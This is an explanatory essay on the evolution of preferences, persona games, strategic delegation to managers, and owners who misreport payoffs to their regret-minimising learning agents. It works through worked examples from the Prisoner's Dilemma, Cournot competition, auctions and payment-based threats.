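Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example that can stand for two people fishing in the same lake. If one fishes with effort x and the other with effort y, the first gets

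(10 − y/2)x − x²

The more one person fishes, the less the other gains from each unit of effort. Two people who maximise this payoff each choose an effort of 4 and get 16.

Suppose a few spiteful people join the population, each maximising their own payoff minus half of the other person's. Against a payoff maximiser, a spiteful person fishes harder, at about 4.52, and the maximiser cuts back to about 3.87 because fishing has become less rewarding. The spiteful person then gets about 16.02 and the maximiser about 14.98. While spiteful people are rare, they nearly always meet maximisers, so they do slightly better than the 16 that maximisers get from each other, and their numbers grow. But when two spiteful people meet, each gets only about 14.81. If these are the only two types, spiteful people stop doing better than maximisers once they make up about 13% of the population.

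Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that some distortion of a player's payoffs is beneficial in almost every game with smooth payoffs and a continuous range of actions. A distortion affects the player's true payoff directly, through its own action, and indirectly, through the other player's response. Suppose one person at the lake raises their effort from 4 to 4.1. This would lower their own payoff by 0.01 if the other person stayed at 4. But the other person cuts back by 0.025, which raises the first person's payoff by about 0.05. With an increase of 0.01, the loss is 0.0001 and the gain is about 0.005. The loss shrinks much faster than the gain because a player in equilibrium is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the slope is zero.

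In their model, a player's modified payoff is its true payoff plus a distortion. The degree of distortion can be positive or negative, as with altruism and spite, and is zero for a payoff maximiser. For almost every combination of payoffs and distortion type, some nonzero degree raises the player's true payoff against an opponent with no distortion. So if preferences that yield higher true payoffs spread, the population never settles on pure payoff maximisation. The same theorem implies that a player can usually gain by hiring a delegate with different preferences.

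The game determines which distortion benefits a person. If each person's effort made the other's more productive, so that y/2 had a plus sign, a little altruism would help instead of a little spite.

The theorem assumes that players see each other's preferences, and it does not cover games with finitely many actions. In Column's game, a bonus has no effect until it reaches 1, so an argument about tiny distortions does not apply. Heifetz and colleagues note that the conclusion can still hold in games with finitely many actions. They cite a proof that, in a symmetric game of this kind, pure payoff maximisation cannot survive if it leads to a symmetric equilibrium worse than the best symmetric outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

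A distortion that benefits one player can still leave a whole population worse off. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), a companion paper by the same economists, analyses a "types game", in which the moves are degrees of distortion and the payoffs are the true payoffs that each pair of types would earn. A type is dominated if some other type earns more against every opponent. If repeatedly removing dominated types leaves only one, a population that starts with every type present converges to it.

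One possible distortion at the lake is overestimating the return on each unit of one's own effort. Heifetz and colleagues give a formula for this kind of game, which yields a long-run bias of about 0.53 on a true base return of 10. Everyone then puts in about 4.21 units of effort and gets a payoff of about 15.51. Nobody could gain by being the only one to drop the bias, but everyone would get 16 if nobody had it.

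### The persona model

A persona is a set of preferences that a player adopts, reveals and must then act on for the length of a game. Wolpert and colleagues' model has five stages:

1. Each player starts with true payoffs and a list of personas it could adopt. All players know one another's payoffs and lists.
2. Each player picks a persona, possibly at random, to maximise its expected true payoff.
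3. The players honestly reveal their personas.
4. They play a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player pursues its persona's aims.
5. The resulting actions determine everyone's true payoffs.

Picking a persona is thus a move in an ordinary game, because a player can work out the resulting actions and its own true payoff for each pair of personas.

Wolpert and colleagues argue that learning which preferences to adopt follows naturally from the evolutionary models. If individuals cannot help revealing their preferences honestly, as those models assume, they could learn to take advantage of this by choosing which preferences to have. Treating preferences as chosen also simplifies the mathematics. Some evolutionary models have no equilibrium, and others give different results for different starting populations. The persona game always has an equilibrium for the kinds of persona they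 consider, though players may have to choose their personas at random.

Wolpert and colleagues identify human personas with moods, emotions and habits, which take time and effort to drop. One of their examples is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They cite an experiment in which people rejected low offers far more often when they had little time to decide. On their account, refusing unfair treatment is a persona that binds people briefly, and with more time they can set it aside and take the money.

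### Why a selfish player might adopt concern for others

Wolpert and colleagues apply the model to a Prisoner's Dilemma with these true payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each player can adopt a selfish persona, which cares only about its own payoff, or a charitable one, which values each outcome at the average of the two players' payoffs. For a charitable player, mutual cooperation is worth 5, mutual defection is worth 4, and either of the other outcomes is worth 3. It therefore cooperates if it expects the other player to cooperate and defects if it expects the other player to defect.

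Two selfish players defect. If a selfish player meets a charitable one, the selfish player defects, and the charitable player sees this coming and defects too. Two charitable players can cooperate. In true payoffs, the choice of personas looks like this:

| | Other selfish | Other charitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Charitable** | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

The charitable persona never earns less than the selfish one, and it earns 1 more when the other player is also charitable. A player who cares only about its own true payoff therefore has a reason to start caring about the other player's payoff.

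An ordinary learning algorithm can learn which persona to adopt. Suppose both players use the multiplicative weights method, with η at 0.1, to choose between personas. If the other player is charitable in the first round, the weight of the charitable persona rises to 1.5 and that of the selfish persona to 1.4. If the other player is selfish, both weights rise to 1.4. The weight of the charitable persona never falls below that of the selfish persona, so both learners come to favour it. If they used the same method to choose between cooperating and defecting, they would come to favour defection. The algorithm holds the other player's choice fixed in both cases, but when that choice is a persona, the other player can still respond to the learner's persona. The learner needs to know what each persona would have earned after the other player responded to it.

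Players have little incentive to become charitable while charity is rare. If a share x of a population is charitable, selfish players average 4 and charitable ones 4 + x, so when 1% are charitable the advantage is only 0.01. If everyone else is selfish, a player gains nothing by becoming charitable. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) finds a similar advantage for altruism in a wide class of social dilemmas. In its model, altruistic preferences can spread because they change how opponents behave. The model assumes that everyone knows how altruistic their opponent is.

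### How much concern is enough

The weights need not be equal. Let s be the weight that a charitable player puts on its own payoff and 1 − s the weight it puts on the other's. Cooperation then requires two things of this player:

- **It must cooperate with a cooperator.** Cooperating is worth 5 to it and defecting is worth 6s, so s can be at most 5/6.
- **It must defect against a defector.** Defecting is worth 4 to it and cooperating is worth 6(1 − s), so s must be above 1 − 4/6, or 1/3.

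If s were lower than this, the charitable player would cooperate even with a selfish one. The selfish player would then get 6, so nobody would want to be charitable. Wolpert and colleagues prove that in games where the exploited cooperator gets 0, the weight s must be above 1 − P/T and no higher than R/T. Here R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and T is the temptation payoff, which a lone defector gets.

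In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, no weight works. If mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection 1 and defecting against a cooperator 5, then s would have to be above 0.8 and no higher than 0.6. A suitable weight exists only if mutual defection pays more than a player gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating. In the main example, mutual defection pays 4, well above the gain of 6 − 5 = 1.

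A "saint", who cares only about the other player, has s = 0 and never does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in another of Wolpert and colleagues' games, two selfish players get 1 each, whereas if Column is a saint, Row gets 3 and Column gets 2. Being able to ignore its own payoffs is therefore worth up to 1 to Column.

The right degree of concern therefore varies from game to game, and working it out each time may take too much effort. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that people instead follow a simple rule, or "personality", such as having the same degree of concern in every game. But if mutual defection paid 2 in the main example, s would have to be above 2/3, so someone who weighed both payoffs equally would be open to exploitation.

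Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, find a similar problem when individuals can choose whom to play with. People who give fixed weights to their own payoff and the pair's total do worse than a rival type in some game, whatever the weights. The preferences that succeed in their model rank the two aims instead of averaging them. For example, when types are visible, individuals can do well by putting the pair's total first and their own share second.

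### How a penalty can destroy cooperation

Suppose both players have a charitable persona with s = 0.35, just inside the range that works. An authority then fines each player 0.5 for defecting. A lone defector now gets 5.5 and mutual defection brings 3.5 each, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. The fine changes how a charitable player responds to a defector:

| Value to the charitable player | No fine | Fine of 0.5 |
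|---|---|---|
| Defecting | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperating | 0.65 × 6 = 3.9 | 0.65 × 5.5 = 3.575 |

Mutual defection now brings two fines, and the charitable player cares about both. Cooperating with a defector brings only one, which the defector pays, and this difference is enough to make the charitable player cooperate. Against a charitable opponent, a selfish player therefore earns 5.5, while a charitable player would earn 5. Against a selfish opponent, a selfish player earns 3.5 and a charitable player earns 0. Both players therefore become selfish and defect, and each earns 3.5, down from 5 before the fine.

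Economists call it "crowding out" when an incentive to behave well makes people behave worse. Some explanations appeal to different kinds of moral sentiment, but Wolpert and colleagues explain it using only self-interest in the choice of persona. If people were simply altruistic, with s fixed at 0.35 for everyone, the same fine would instead make them cooperate in more situations, because they would now cooperate with defectors too.

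In this example, the effect occurs only within a narrow range of values. When s = 0.35, the fine must exceed about 0.29. When s is 0.4 or higher, no fine below 1 produces the effect, and a fine above 1 would remove the gain from exploiting a cooperator.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes another way that support for good behaviour can backfire. In its model, people play according to their preferences in the short run, and natural selection changes how many are conditional cooperators. The paper concludes that moral AI creates selection pressure against the preferences that make it valuable.

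### Benefit and robustness

Charitable players may misjudge payoffs or make mistakes, so it matters how strongly they prefer the right action. Wolpert and colleagues measure this with two margins. Facing a cooperator, a charitable player prefers cooperating by 5 − 6s. Facing a defector, it prefers defecting by 4 − 6(1 − s). With equal weights (s = 1/2), these margins are 2 and 1. The benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection is 5 − 4 = 1.

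The two margins and the benefit add up to twice the payoff for mutual cooperation minus the temptation payoff, which is 4 here. With those two payoffs fixed, one of the three quantities can grow only if another shrinks. For example, if the payoff for mutual defection were 3.2, the benefit would rise to 1.8, but the margin against a defector would fall to 0.2. A small error could then lead the charitable player to cooperate with someone who exploits it. Wolpert and colleagues state that the sum is at most 1, but this assumes payoffs scaled so that the temptation payoff is 1. Without that scaling, the upper limit is the temptation payoff, 6 in this example.

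They conclude that the more a society benefits from cooperation, the more fragile the cooperation is. That holds when the benefit grows because mutual defection gets worse, but not when it grows because mutual cooperation gets better. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 5.5, the benefit would be 1.5 and the margins 2.5 and 1, so cooperation would be more valuable and more secure.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

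Wolpert and colleagues compare the model with experiments on the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline has destroyed two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller separately to claim a value from 2 to 101. It pays both the lower of the two claims, plus 2 for the traveller who claimed less and minus 2 for the other. Each traveller wants to undercut the other by 1, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim 2. In experiments, however, even game theorists playing for real money tend to claim amounts not much below 101.

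Wolpert and colleagues allow two personas, one fully rational and one that picks a claim at random. Against a random claimant, a rational traveller does best to claim 97 or 98. The average payoffs are then:

| | Other rational | Other random |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | 2, 2 | 49.6, 53.3 |
| **Random** | 53.3, 49.6 | 34.8, 34.8 |

In two of the three equilibria, one traveller is rational and the other is random, and the random one earns more. In the third, each traveller adopts the random persona with probability 0.78. If the three equilibria are equally likely, about 40% of all claims are 97 or 98.

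This prediction only roughly matches the high claims in the experiments. About 31% of the predicted claims fall in the lower half of the range, which seems too many if people mostly claim close to 101. Wolpert and colleagues chose the two personas because people seem to act sometimes rationally and sometimes randomly. They call the comparison informal because the model has several equilibria.

A better test is to vary the bonus and penalty. As they grow, the rational persona gets more weight in the model, and above about 38 both travellers are always rational and claim 2. Wolpert and colleagues report that this agrees with experiments that varied the amount. The standard theory predicts claims of 2 at every level, so it cannot explain why claims change with the amount.

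The model also predicts that people will act on their true payoffs when they play against a simple computer program, because the program cannot respond to a persona. Wolpert and colleagues cite experiments, including some on the Ultimatum Game, in which people behave differently towards programs than towards other people.

Unpredictability can also help a learner. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) studies a population in which natural selection acts on how sensitive individuals are to payoffs when they learn. This sensitivity does not always keep rising, because noisy learning can give an individual a strategic advantage.

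### What the model leaves open

The model's predictions depend heavily on which personas players may adopt. If the travellers can also adopt a persona that is indifferent between all outcomes, two indifferent travellers might claim 40 and 60. If one of them switches to another persona, the other is willing to claim 2, which limits the switcher's payoff to 2. Neither gains by switching, so these claims are an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, 9,606 of the 10,000 possible pairs of claims are equilibria.

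Wolpert and colleagues prove in general that if every player is allowed to be indifferent, any combination of definite actions can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure when the others try to keep its payoff down. They argue that people can have only a few personas, because tone of voice and body language convey little information and comparing many personas takes too much effort. But a short list of personas could still include indifference. They do not try to explain why people have some personas and not others.

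Even the Prisoner's Dilemma result depends on which equilibrium the players reach. A charitable player who defects against defectors has no reason to cooperate with another charitable player who is defecting, so the two can get stuck in mutual defection. Wolpert and colleagues assume that players are "optimistic" and expect the equilibrium that is best for them. Without that assumption, a player may gain nothing by becoming charitable.

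The model also assumes that personas are binding. If a player could reveal a charitable persona and then act selfishly, both players would go back to defecting. The model contains no learning rule, although Wolpert and colleagues describe the choice of persona as learning. The model assumes that players have already found an equilibrium and does not specify what kind of training would give an agent a persona or stop the agent from dropping it.

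*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) trains agents in a system that works on two timescales. In one of its games, groups of five agents collect apples, which grow only if some agents leave the field to clean up waste. Cleaning earns nothing. Each agent learns from its own apples plus an "intrinsic reward", which a small neural network calculates from the rewards of all five agents. An evolutionary process slowly changes this reward network, which otherwise stays fixed while the agents learn how to act.

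Wang and colleagues note that evolutionary theory predicts altruism will not emerge if agents meet at random and selection favours the reward networks whose own agents collect the most. They therefore gave all five agents in a group the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total. This produced cooperation without anyone designing the intrinsic reward by hand.

The experiment shows that training can produce modified payoffs and then teach agents to act on them. But it rewarded what was good for the group, so it does not show that an agent would gain by adopting such payoffs on its own. Wang and colleagues also point out that agents in games like these usually have no honest signal of how cooperative the others are, whereas the persona model assumes they do.

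## Giving a learning agent payoffs that differ from its owner's

An owner can also give an agent modified payoffs directly. For example, advertisers often bid for space on web pages through automated agents. The advertiser enters a value for an ad slot, which need not be the true value, and the agent uses it to bid in repeated auctions.

### Hiring a manager with other aims

Economists met the same question in firms whose owners hire managers. Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) was an early work on "strategic delegation", in which an owner who cares only about profit gains by hiring someone with different incentives. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed two competing firms. Each owner picks a weight α and rewards its manager in proportion to

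α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

The managers then learn each other's weights and compete. Profit is revenue minus cost, so the weighted sum of profit and revenue equals revenue minus α times cost. A manager whose α is 0.8 therefore acts as if each unit cost 80% of its true cost.

Suppose the managers choose quantities, and the price falls as total output rises. A manager who gives costs less weight produces more. The rival manager expects this and produces less, because extra output would now sell for less. This gives the owner the advantage of a Stackelberg leader over the rival manager.

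When firms sell different products and compete on price, owners earn more by discouraging sales. Suppose each firm sells 10 units minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and each unit costs 2. Two profit-maximising managers both charge 8 and earn 36. If one owner makes its manager act as if each unit cost 3, that manager charges about 8.53 and the rival raises its price to about 8.13. The owner's profit rises to 36.15 and the rival's to 37.62. If both owners do this, each firm earns about 37.78 and buyers pay more.

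Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms that choose quantities behave more competitively and firms that choose prices behave more like a cartel. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, showed that this difference disappears if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives. With linear demand and constant costs, rewarding managers on a mix of their own firm's profit and its rival's is enough.

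An owner could also try to lead by ordering the manager to produce a fixed quantity, but Fershtman and Judd assume that owners write contracts before they know the state of the market, so each wants a manager who will respond to conditions. Fershtman and Judd also assume that managers know one another's contracts, but expect that repeated play would reveal the incentives anyway.

### The owners' meta-game

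Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, replace the managers with regret-minimising agents. Each owner has true payoffs, described by one or more parameters, and reports parameters to its agent once, at the start. The agents then play the same game for T rounds. After each round, every agent sees what all the agents did and updates its behaviour, using the payoffs its owner reported. The owner receives the average true payoff:

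U = (1/T) × (sum over all rounds of the owner's true payoff from what the agents did)

Reports affect this sum only by changing what the agents do. The owners are therefore playing a meta-game in which their moves are the payoffs they give their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan call it manipulation-free if truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no owner could gain by misreporting while the others report truthfully.

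To analyse the meta-game, Kolumbus and Nisan need to know how the agents end up playing. The average play of agents with vanishing regret approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the players' actions follow a joint pattern, and no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed action while the others kept to the pattern. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but other patterns may too. If a game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, the average play of any regret-minimising agents must approach it. Kolumbus and Nisan study three kinds of game where this holds.

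### When a player has a dominant action

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that an owner with a dominant action gains by misreporting its payoffs to its agent if the owner's Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium and it may enter a wide enough range of payoffs. This holds even though an agent given the true payoffs would learn the dominant action, which is best whatever the other agent does.

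In the proof, the owner reports payoffs that make its Stackelberg action dominant. Its agent learns to play that action, and the other agent learns the best response. For Column in the running example, that action is Left, and the flat bonus of 2 makes it dominant. The same proof works without a dominant action if repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves a single outcome and the owner would earn more as Stackelberg leader.

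In games where each player has two actions, misreporting a single number is enough. Kolumbus and Nisan illustrate this with a game in which Bottom is Row's dominant action. Column's example payoffs in the bottom row are 2 and 1, but only the difference between them affects how the agents play.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

With truthful reports, Row's agent learns Bottom, Column's agent learns Left, and Row gets 2. Suppose Row's owner instead reports a payoff of 5 for Top/Left, where the true payoff is 1. Bottom is then no longer dominant in the reported game, whose only equilibrium is mixed.

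Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's agent is indifferent between its actions when 5q + 3(1 − q) equals 2q + 4(1 − q), which gives q = 1/4. Column's agent is indifferent when Row plays Top half the time. Row's true payoff then averages 2.5 when it plays Top and 3.5 when it plays Bottom, so its owner gets 3 on average.

In a mixed equilibrium, each agent's probabilities have to keep the other agent indifferent. Changing the payoffs of Row's agent therefore changes how often Column's agent plays Left, but not the probabilities Row's agent plays. A larger misreport pushes the probability of Left towards zero and Row's payoff towards 3.5, the most Row could get by committing to a mixture of actions.

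Column's owner can respond by misreporting its payoff of 3 for Top/Left. The closer the reported payoff is to 4, the more often Row has to play Top to keep Column's agent indifferent.

| Row's report (truth 1) | Column's report (truth 3) | Probability of Top | Probability of Left | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3, 2.5 |
| Very high | 3 | 1/2 | Near 0 | Near 3.5, 2.5 |
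| Very high | Just under 4 | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 3, 4 |

The last line is almost an equilibrium of the meta-game, in that neither owner can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report. No exact equilibrium exists, because a slightly more extreme report is always slightly better. Both owners get more than they would from truthful reports.

In the running example, Column's owner can also benefit from misreporting a single payoff, by adding a bonus to Up/Left alone. With a bonus of 2, Column gets about 3.21, as before. With a bonus of 10, Row's agent plays Up only a tenth of the time, and Column gets about 5.21. Larger bonuses bring Column close to 5.71, its payoff from the best mixed commitment.

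### Two firms that understate their costs

Misreporting can also leave every owner worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan show this with a Cournot competition in which two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂. The price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit truly costs 1/2. The owners report costs x₁ and x₂ to their agents.

Firm 1's agent tries to maximise q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂ − x₁), so its best response is (1 − x₁ − q₂)/2. Solving this together with the matching equation for Firm 2 gives

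q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3

With truthful reports, each firm produces 1/6 and the price is 2/3. Each unit sells for 1/6 more than it costs, so each firm's profit is 1/36, or about 0.0278.

Now suppose only Firm 1's owner misreports, entering a cost of 3/8. Its agent produces 1/4, and Firm 2's agent cuts back to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, so Firm 1 earns 1/8 per unit, for a profit of 1/32, or about 0.0313. If Firm 2 had kept producing 1/6, Firm 1's profit from producing 1/4 would have been 1/48, less than before the misreport. Firm 1's gain comes entirely from Firm 2 cutting its output. Firm 2's profit falls to 1/64.

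Firm 2's owner can do the same. Firm 1's best report is (2 − x₂)/4, which gives 3/8 when x₂ is 1/2. Firm 2's follows the same formula, so the two reports are best responses to each other when both equal a value x that satisfies x = (2 − x)/4, which gives x = 2/5. Each firm then produces 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each earns 1/50.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
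| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36, 1/36 |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32, 1/64 |
| 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50, 1/50 |

Both owners would prefer that both reported truthfully, but an owner who returned to truthful reporting while the other did not would get only about 0.018. Buyers benefit from the lower price. Their gain, measured as half the square of total output, as is standard with this kind of demand, rises from about 0.056 to 0.08. This increase is larger than the firms' combined loss.

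Strategic delegation gives the same figures. In Fershtman and Judd's formula, a manager with a weight α of 3/4 treats a cost of 1/2 as 3/8, and a manager with the equilibrium weight of 4/5 treats it as 2/5.

If one firm's costs are much lower, its owner may be able to drive the other out. Suppose Firm 1's true cost is 0.3 and Firm 2's is 0.6. With truthful reports, Firm 1 earns about 0.111 and Firm 2 makes a tiny profit. If Firm 1's owner reports 0.2 instead, its agent produces 0.4 and Firm 2's agent does best to produce nothing. Firm 1's profit rises to 0.12, and the price still falls, from about 0.63 to 0.6.

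Kolumbus and Nisan prove that truthful reports are an equilibrium in these markets only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway or if both true costs are zero. Owners with zero costs cannot understate them, because the model does not allow negative reports.

### Opposing interests

In some games, misreporting by both sides cancels out. One of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples is a variant of matching pennies, where Row wants the two actions to match and Column wants them to differ:

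| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

With truthful reports, Row plays Top two-thirds of the time and Column plays Left two-fifths of the time. Row gets 1/5 and Column gets 1/3. In a simulation of 50,000 rounds with multiplicative weights agents, the agents' behaviour kept cycling, but the averages were close to the prediction. Row played Top in 66.5% of rounds, and Column played Left in 40.5%.

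Row's owner can gain by reporting that its best outcome, Top/Left, is worth 1 instead of 2. Its agent then plays Bottom more, because Top is now worth less to it. Column's agent responds by playing Left more, since Bottom/Left is worth 3 to Column. Once Column's agent plays Left half the time, Row's agent is willing to play Top again, and it ends up playing Top two-thirds of the time, as before. But because Column's agent now plays Left more often, Row's true payoff rises from 1/5 to 1/3, while Column's stays at 1/3.

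Column's owner can also gain by being the only one to misreport. If it reports 1 instead of 3, it gets 2/5. If both owners report 1, Row gets 1/4 and Column gets 1/2. Both do better than with the truth, but this pair of reports is not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium, Row's owner reports 3 and Column's owner reports 1/3, and their true payoffs are again 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in all two-action games with opposing interests of this kind. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium only when the game's equilibrium stays the same if the players swap places.

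### Auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person who bids directly can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people have a reason to bid less than that value. In separate work, Kolumbus and Nisan found that these incentives reverse when learning agents bid on their owners' behalf. Owners do best to report their true values to their agents in first-price auctions, but can gain by misreporting them in second-price auctions.

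To see why reporting true values to the agents works in a first-price auction, suppose the item is worth 10 to one owner and 6 to the other, and both report truthfully. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, consider agents that use common "mean-based" learning methods, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. They explain that if the agents' bids settle, the higher-value agent wins at a price of about 6, so its owner gains about 4. If that owner reported 8 instead, the result would be the same, and if it reported 5, its agent would lose. The other owner could win only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay about 10 for something worth 6.

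In a second-price auction, an agent that keeps losing gets nothing from any losing bid, so it has no reason to learn to bid its true value of 6. The winner therefore tends to pay less than 6. Because the agents do not settle on truthful bids, the usual argument for truthful reporting no longer applies.

### When agents can pay one another

Kolumbus and colleagues also let each owner give its agent a payment policy, which specifies how much the agent pays each of the other agents after each possible outcome. The agents learn from payoffs that include these payments, and the owners fund all the payments themselves.

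In one example, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection gives each 1/3. If Agent 1 defects while Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets 2 and Agent 2 gets nothing. Agent 1's owner offers slightly more than 1/3 each time Agent 2 cooperates. Cooperation becomes dominant for Agent 2, while Agent 1 keeps defecting. Agent 1's owner ends up with almost 1.67 and Agent 2's owner with just over 0.33, so the total triples from 2/3 to 2.

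This arrangement is nearly an equilibrium of the owners' game, and so is the reverse, in which Agent 2's owner pays Agent 1 to cooperate. The reverse gives a total of only 1, because Agent 2 gains less from exploiting a cooperator than Agent 1 does.

Kolumbus and colleagues give a general condition for when such a policy benefits an owner who wants to move the agents from their current outcome to a new one. For each other player, the condition uses the most that player could get by responding to the new outcome, minus what it gets now. The owner gains exactly when the total payoff of all players rises by more than the sum of these differences.

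In the running example, the agents start at Up/Right, where Row gets 6 and Column gets 1. Column's owner would like Down/Left, where each gets 5, which raises the total payoff by 3. Row's best response to Left gives it 5, so its payoff changes by −1. Column's owner gains the increase in the total minus Row's change, which is 3 − (−1) = 4.

Column's owner can achieve this by promising to pay Row a large sum whenever Column plays Right. Column's agent learns to avoid Right, Row's agent learns to play Down, and in the long run Column's owner pays almost nothing. The promise works like Schelling's penalty for backing out, except that the penalty would go to the other player.

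Row's owner would not pay for the same move, because Row would lose 2. Column could get 6 by responding to Down, which is 5 more than it gets now, but the players' total would rise by only 3.

Owners can often gain by making payments. If the outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium but the agents have settled on a different outcome, at least one owner can gain by paying to move them to it. An owner can also gain from payments in any two-player game with finitely many actions where learning leads to a single outcome and the two players' Stackelberg outcomes give different payoffs. The running example is such a game, since Row would choose Up as leader and Column would choose Left as leader.

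With only two players, neither owner can be worse off in an equilibrium of the payment game than without payments. An owner who was worse off could pay back whatever it received and drop its other payments, restoring the original game. This argument fails if two players can agree on payments that hurt a third.

An auctioneer can lose revenue in the same way. Suppose two agents bid in a second-price auction for owners who value the item at 10 and 6. The owner who values it at 10 promises to pay the other agent a tiny amount for bidding zero, and a very large amount whenever the owner's own agent bids anything but 10. The owner's agent learns to bid 10, the other learns to bid zero, and the auctioneer gets almost nothing.

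In a first-price auction with the same values, the best simple policy for the higher-value owner is to pay the other agent 3, half of the lower value, each time it bids zero. The owners then average 4.9 and 3, compared with 4 and 0 before. All bids fall between 0 and 3, so the auctioneer gets less than half of the original price of 6. Some value is lost because the lower-value bidder sometimes wins, but this loss is at most about 9% across all pairs of values. Unlike payments, misreporting alone cannot produce such collusion in first-price auctions.

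### Offers that alter the game

Payments can also serve as a threat, as in the game where Column offers to pay Row 2 for each play of Top unless Row hands over 3. Ramírez and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

The threat has to meet three conditions. The payment must make Top better for Row whatever Column does, so it has to exceed 1. Column must then prefer Left to Right, as it does here (14 against 13). Row must also keep more by paying the fee than it would get at Top/Left with the payment. With a payment of 2, Row would get 6 there, so it should agree to any fee below 4.

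The offer must also bind Column if Row refuses. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the player making the offer could deposit the money with a notary or use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically.

| | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 10 | 10 |
| Row pays the fee | 7 | 13 |
| Row refuses | 6 | 12 |

When Ramírez and colleagues simulated multiplicative weights agents, Row's agent learned to refuse and play Top, although a player who reasons ahead would pay. Column's agent starts by playing Left and Right equally often, so Row earns 8.5 on average by refusing and playing Top, but 4.5 by paying and playing Bottom. By the time Column's agent has learned to answer a refusal with Left, Row's agent rarely pays, so Column's agent has little chance to learn to answer payment with Right. Row still does better to refuse unless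 Column's agent would answer payment with Right more than 80% of the time.

Column still gains from the offer, getting 12 instead of 10, but Row loses 4 and the total falls from 20 to 18. An outsider that made the same offer would lose money. It would expect to collect 3 from Row but would instead have to pay 2 each time Row played Top.

Row can also counter the outsider's offer by refusing it and promising Column 2 for playing Right. The agents then settle on Top/Right, where Row gets 9 and Column gets 15. Row is still slightly worse off than if nobody had made an offer, but the outsider pays 2 and collects nothing. In this case the agents do reach the predicted outcome, so whether a threat against learners succeeds can depend on what each agent gets to practise.

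### What learning adds

The agent keeps the commitment because it calculates regret from the reported payoffs. With the bonus for Left, Column's agent has no regret when it plays Left and Row plays Down. If it learned from the true payoffs, it would move towards Right, and its owner would get a lower payoff.

The other agent does not have to know about the misreport, because a regret-minimising agent only needs to observe what the other agents do. Ramírez and colleagues point out that the goals owners give their agents show up through play, so nobody has to announce them. By contrast, Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's contracts, and in the persona model players reveal their personas honestly.

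In the two-firm example, the owner who changes its agent's payoffs earns less until the other agent responds. Suppose each agent follows a simpler rule than regret minimisation and plays the best response to the other's last quantity. Each firm starts by producing 1/6, and then Firm 1's owner changes its reported cost to 3/8. In the next round, Firm 1 produces about 0.229 while Firm 2 still produces 1/6, so Firm 1's profit drops from 0.0278 to 0.0239. Firm 2's agent then cuts its output to about 0.135, simply because Firm 1 is producing more, and Firm 1's profit rises to about 0.0310. After some further adjustment, it settles at 1/32, or about 0.0313.

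The two regret-minimising agents do not try to influence each other. They do not punish or reward, and they have no model of how others will respond. The owner does the strategic reasoning when it chooses which payoffs to report. Kolumbus and Nisan note that their results would hold for any device that takes the reports and finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the reported game, so the gain does not depend on learning itself. Learning is one way to reach that equilibrium, and it does not require the agents to see each other's payoffs.

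### What the results assume

The guarantees cover average play over a very long time, and they apply to all regret-minimising agents only if the reported game has a single coarse correlated equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any finite game with more than one such equilibrium, some regret-minimising agents never settle, even on average. Their play swings between two equilibria in longer and longer phases. An owner in such a game cannot predict the effect of a report without knowing which learning methods the agents use.

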